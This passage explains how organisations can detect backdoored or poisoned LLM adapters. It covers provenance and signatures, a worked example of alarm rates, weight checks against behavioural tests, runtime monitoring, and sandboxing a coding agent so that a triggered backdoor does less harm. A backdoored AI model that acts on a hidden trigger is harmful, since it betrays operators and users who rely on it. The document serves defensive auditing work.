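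A weight check is more useful if the auditor first looks at provenance, the record of who made a model and from what. A digital signature can show that a file comes from the publisher it names, which would expose an impostor like PoisonGPT, but not that the publisher's training data was clean. Provenance can still help the auditor identify where poisoned models are more likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 adapters come from unknown accounts, including eight of the ten poisoned ones. Running the example detector on those 1,000 would give about eight real alarms and ten false ones, so over 40 percent of alarms would be real. The two poisoned adapters from established publishers would go unchecked, so an organisation with a lot to lose should inspect adapters from those publishers as well.

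Behavioural tests and weight checks suit different problems. Behavioural tests are good at finding behaviour that is always present, such as poor accuracy or a tendency to flatter, but they are weak where the tester doesn't know what to look for. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft just built a scanner that exposes hidden LLM backdoors*, Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and assurance against unknown manipulation the more critical challenge. A weight check can help by suggesting a possible trigger, such as a word that ranks unusually high, which behavioural tests can then confirm.

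Once the model is in service, monitoring can catch backdoors that the earlier checks missed. An operator who has already computed the weight difference can reuse its strongest directions in WeightWatch with little extra work. Limiting what an agent can do also helps. A coding agent that runs in an isolated environment without passwords or access to production servers can do much less harm if someone triggers a backdoor, even if no detector notices it.
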